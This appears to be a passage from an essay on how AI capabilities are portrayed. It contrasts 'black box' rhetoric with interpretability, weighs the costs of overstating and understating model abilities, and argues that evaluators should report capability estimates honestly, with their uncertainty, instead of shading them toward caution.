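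Campolo and Crawford show that leading researchers use the language of magic, but their paper doesn't measure how that language affects anyone. Some of the people they quote used it as criticism. Ali Rahimi of Google, for example, compared machine learning to alchemy because he thought the field didn't understand its own methods.

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that companies benefit when AI seems mysterious, because a product its makers can't fully control would otherwise look badly made. He separates interpretability, which concerns the network's internal calculations, from transparency, which concerns information a company could publish at any time, such as its training data and the hidden instructions it gives a model. Talk of a "black box" can make both look like unsolved scientific problems, though he describes undisclosed rules as "just a policy decision."

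The reply is that the scientific ignorance is real, and admitting it can be a warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025) that people outside the field are right to be concerned that developers don't understand their own creations, and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Salvaggio accepts that this is accurate in context. He objects when Amodei uses the same ignorance to explain why larger models become intelligent, because he doesn't think they do.

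I think both sides are partly right. Amodei cites ignorance as a reason for concern and research, not as proof of intelligence. But a warning can also advertise a product, because a model that needs special protection sounds powerful. Readers seldom need to work out the motive, because they can ask for the test results and ask whether each unknown is a scientific problem or a company secret.

Salvaggio sometimes underclaims. He writes that we know how language models work because they associate words in a mathematical space. Like "it only predicts the next word", that description fits strong and weak models alike.

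### The costs of claiming too much or too little

Overstating and understating an AI's abilities both do harm. A tenant who reads that a system has "mastered contract law" may sign a lease without seeing a lawyer, even though the system misses 13% of faults. Another tenant, who can't afford a lawyer, may sign with no check at all after reading that the system "only matches patterns", when it would probably have found the problem.

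Regulators who mistake a weak model for a dangerous one may restrict useful research and have less time for systems that need attention. If they miss a dangerous model, they may be unable to correct the mistake, since developers often can't take back a model once they have published its weights. Safety teams lose credibility if they repeatedly announce dangers that further testing doesn't support, but they need time to build safeguards before a capability arrives. Anthropic used the release of Claude Opus 4 to develop and test its safeguards before it knew they were necessary, and accepted that they would occasionally block legitimate questions.

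Overestimating and underestimating a capability are seldom equally harmful, so evaluators may be tempted to adjust the estimate towards the safer mistake. An evaluator who measured 30% might report 40% to be careful. Her manager, who doesn't know this, might add another 10 points for the same reason. The model would then reach the 50% threshold although neither of them believes its success rate is that high. A different manager, worried about alarming customers, might subtract 10 points instead.

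The evaluator should report 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points and a 9% chance of exceeding the threshold. Whoever decides on the safeguards can then weigh that chance and the consequences of each option, and record caution as the reason for the decision.
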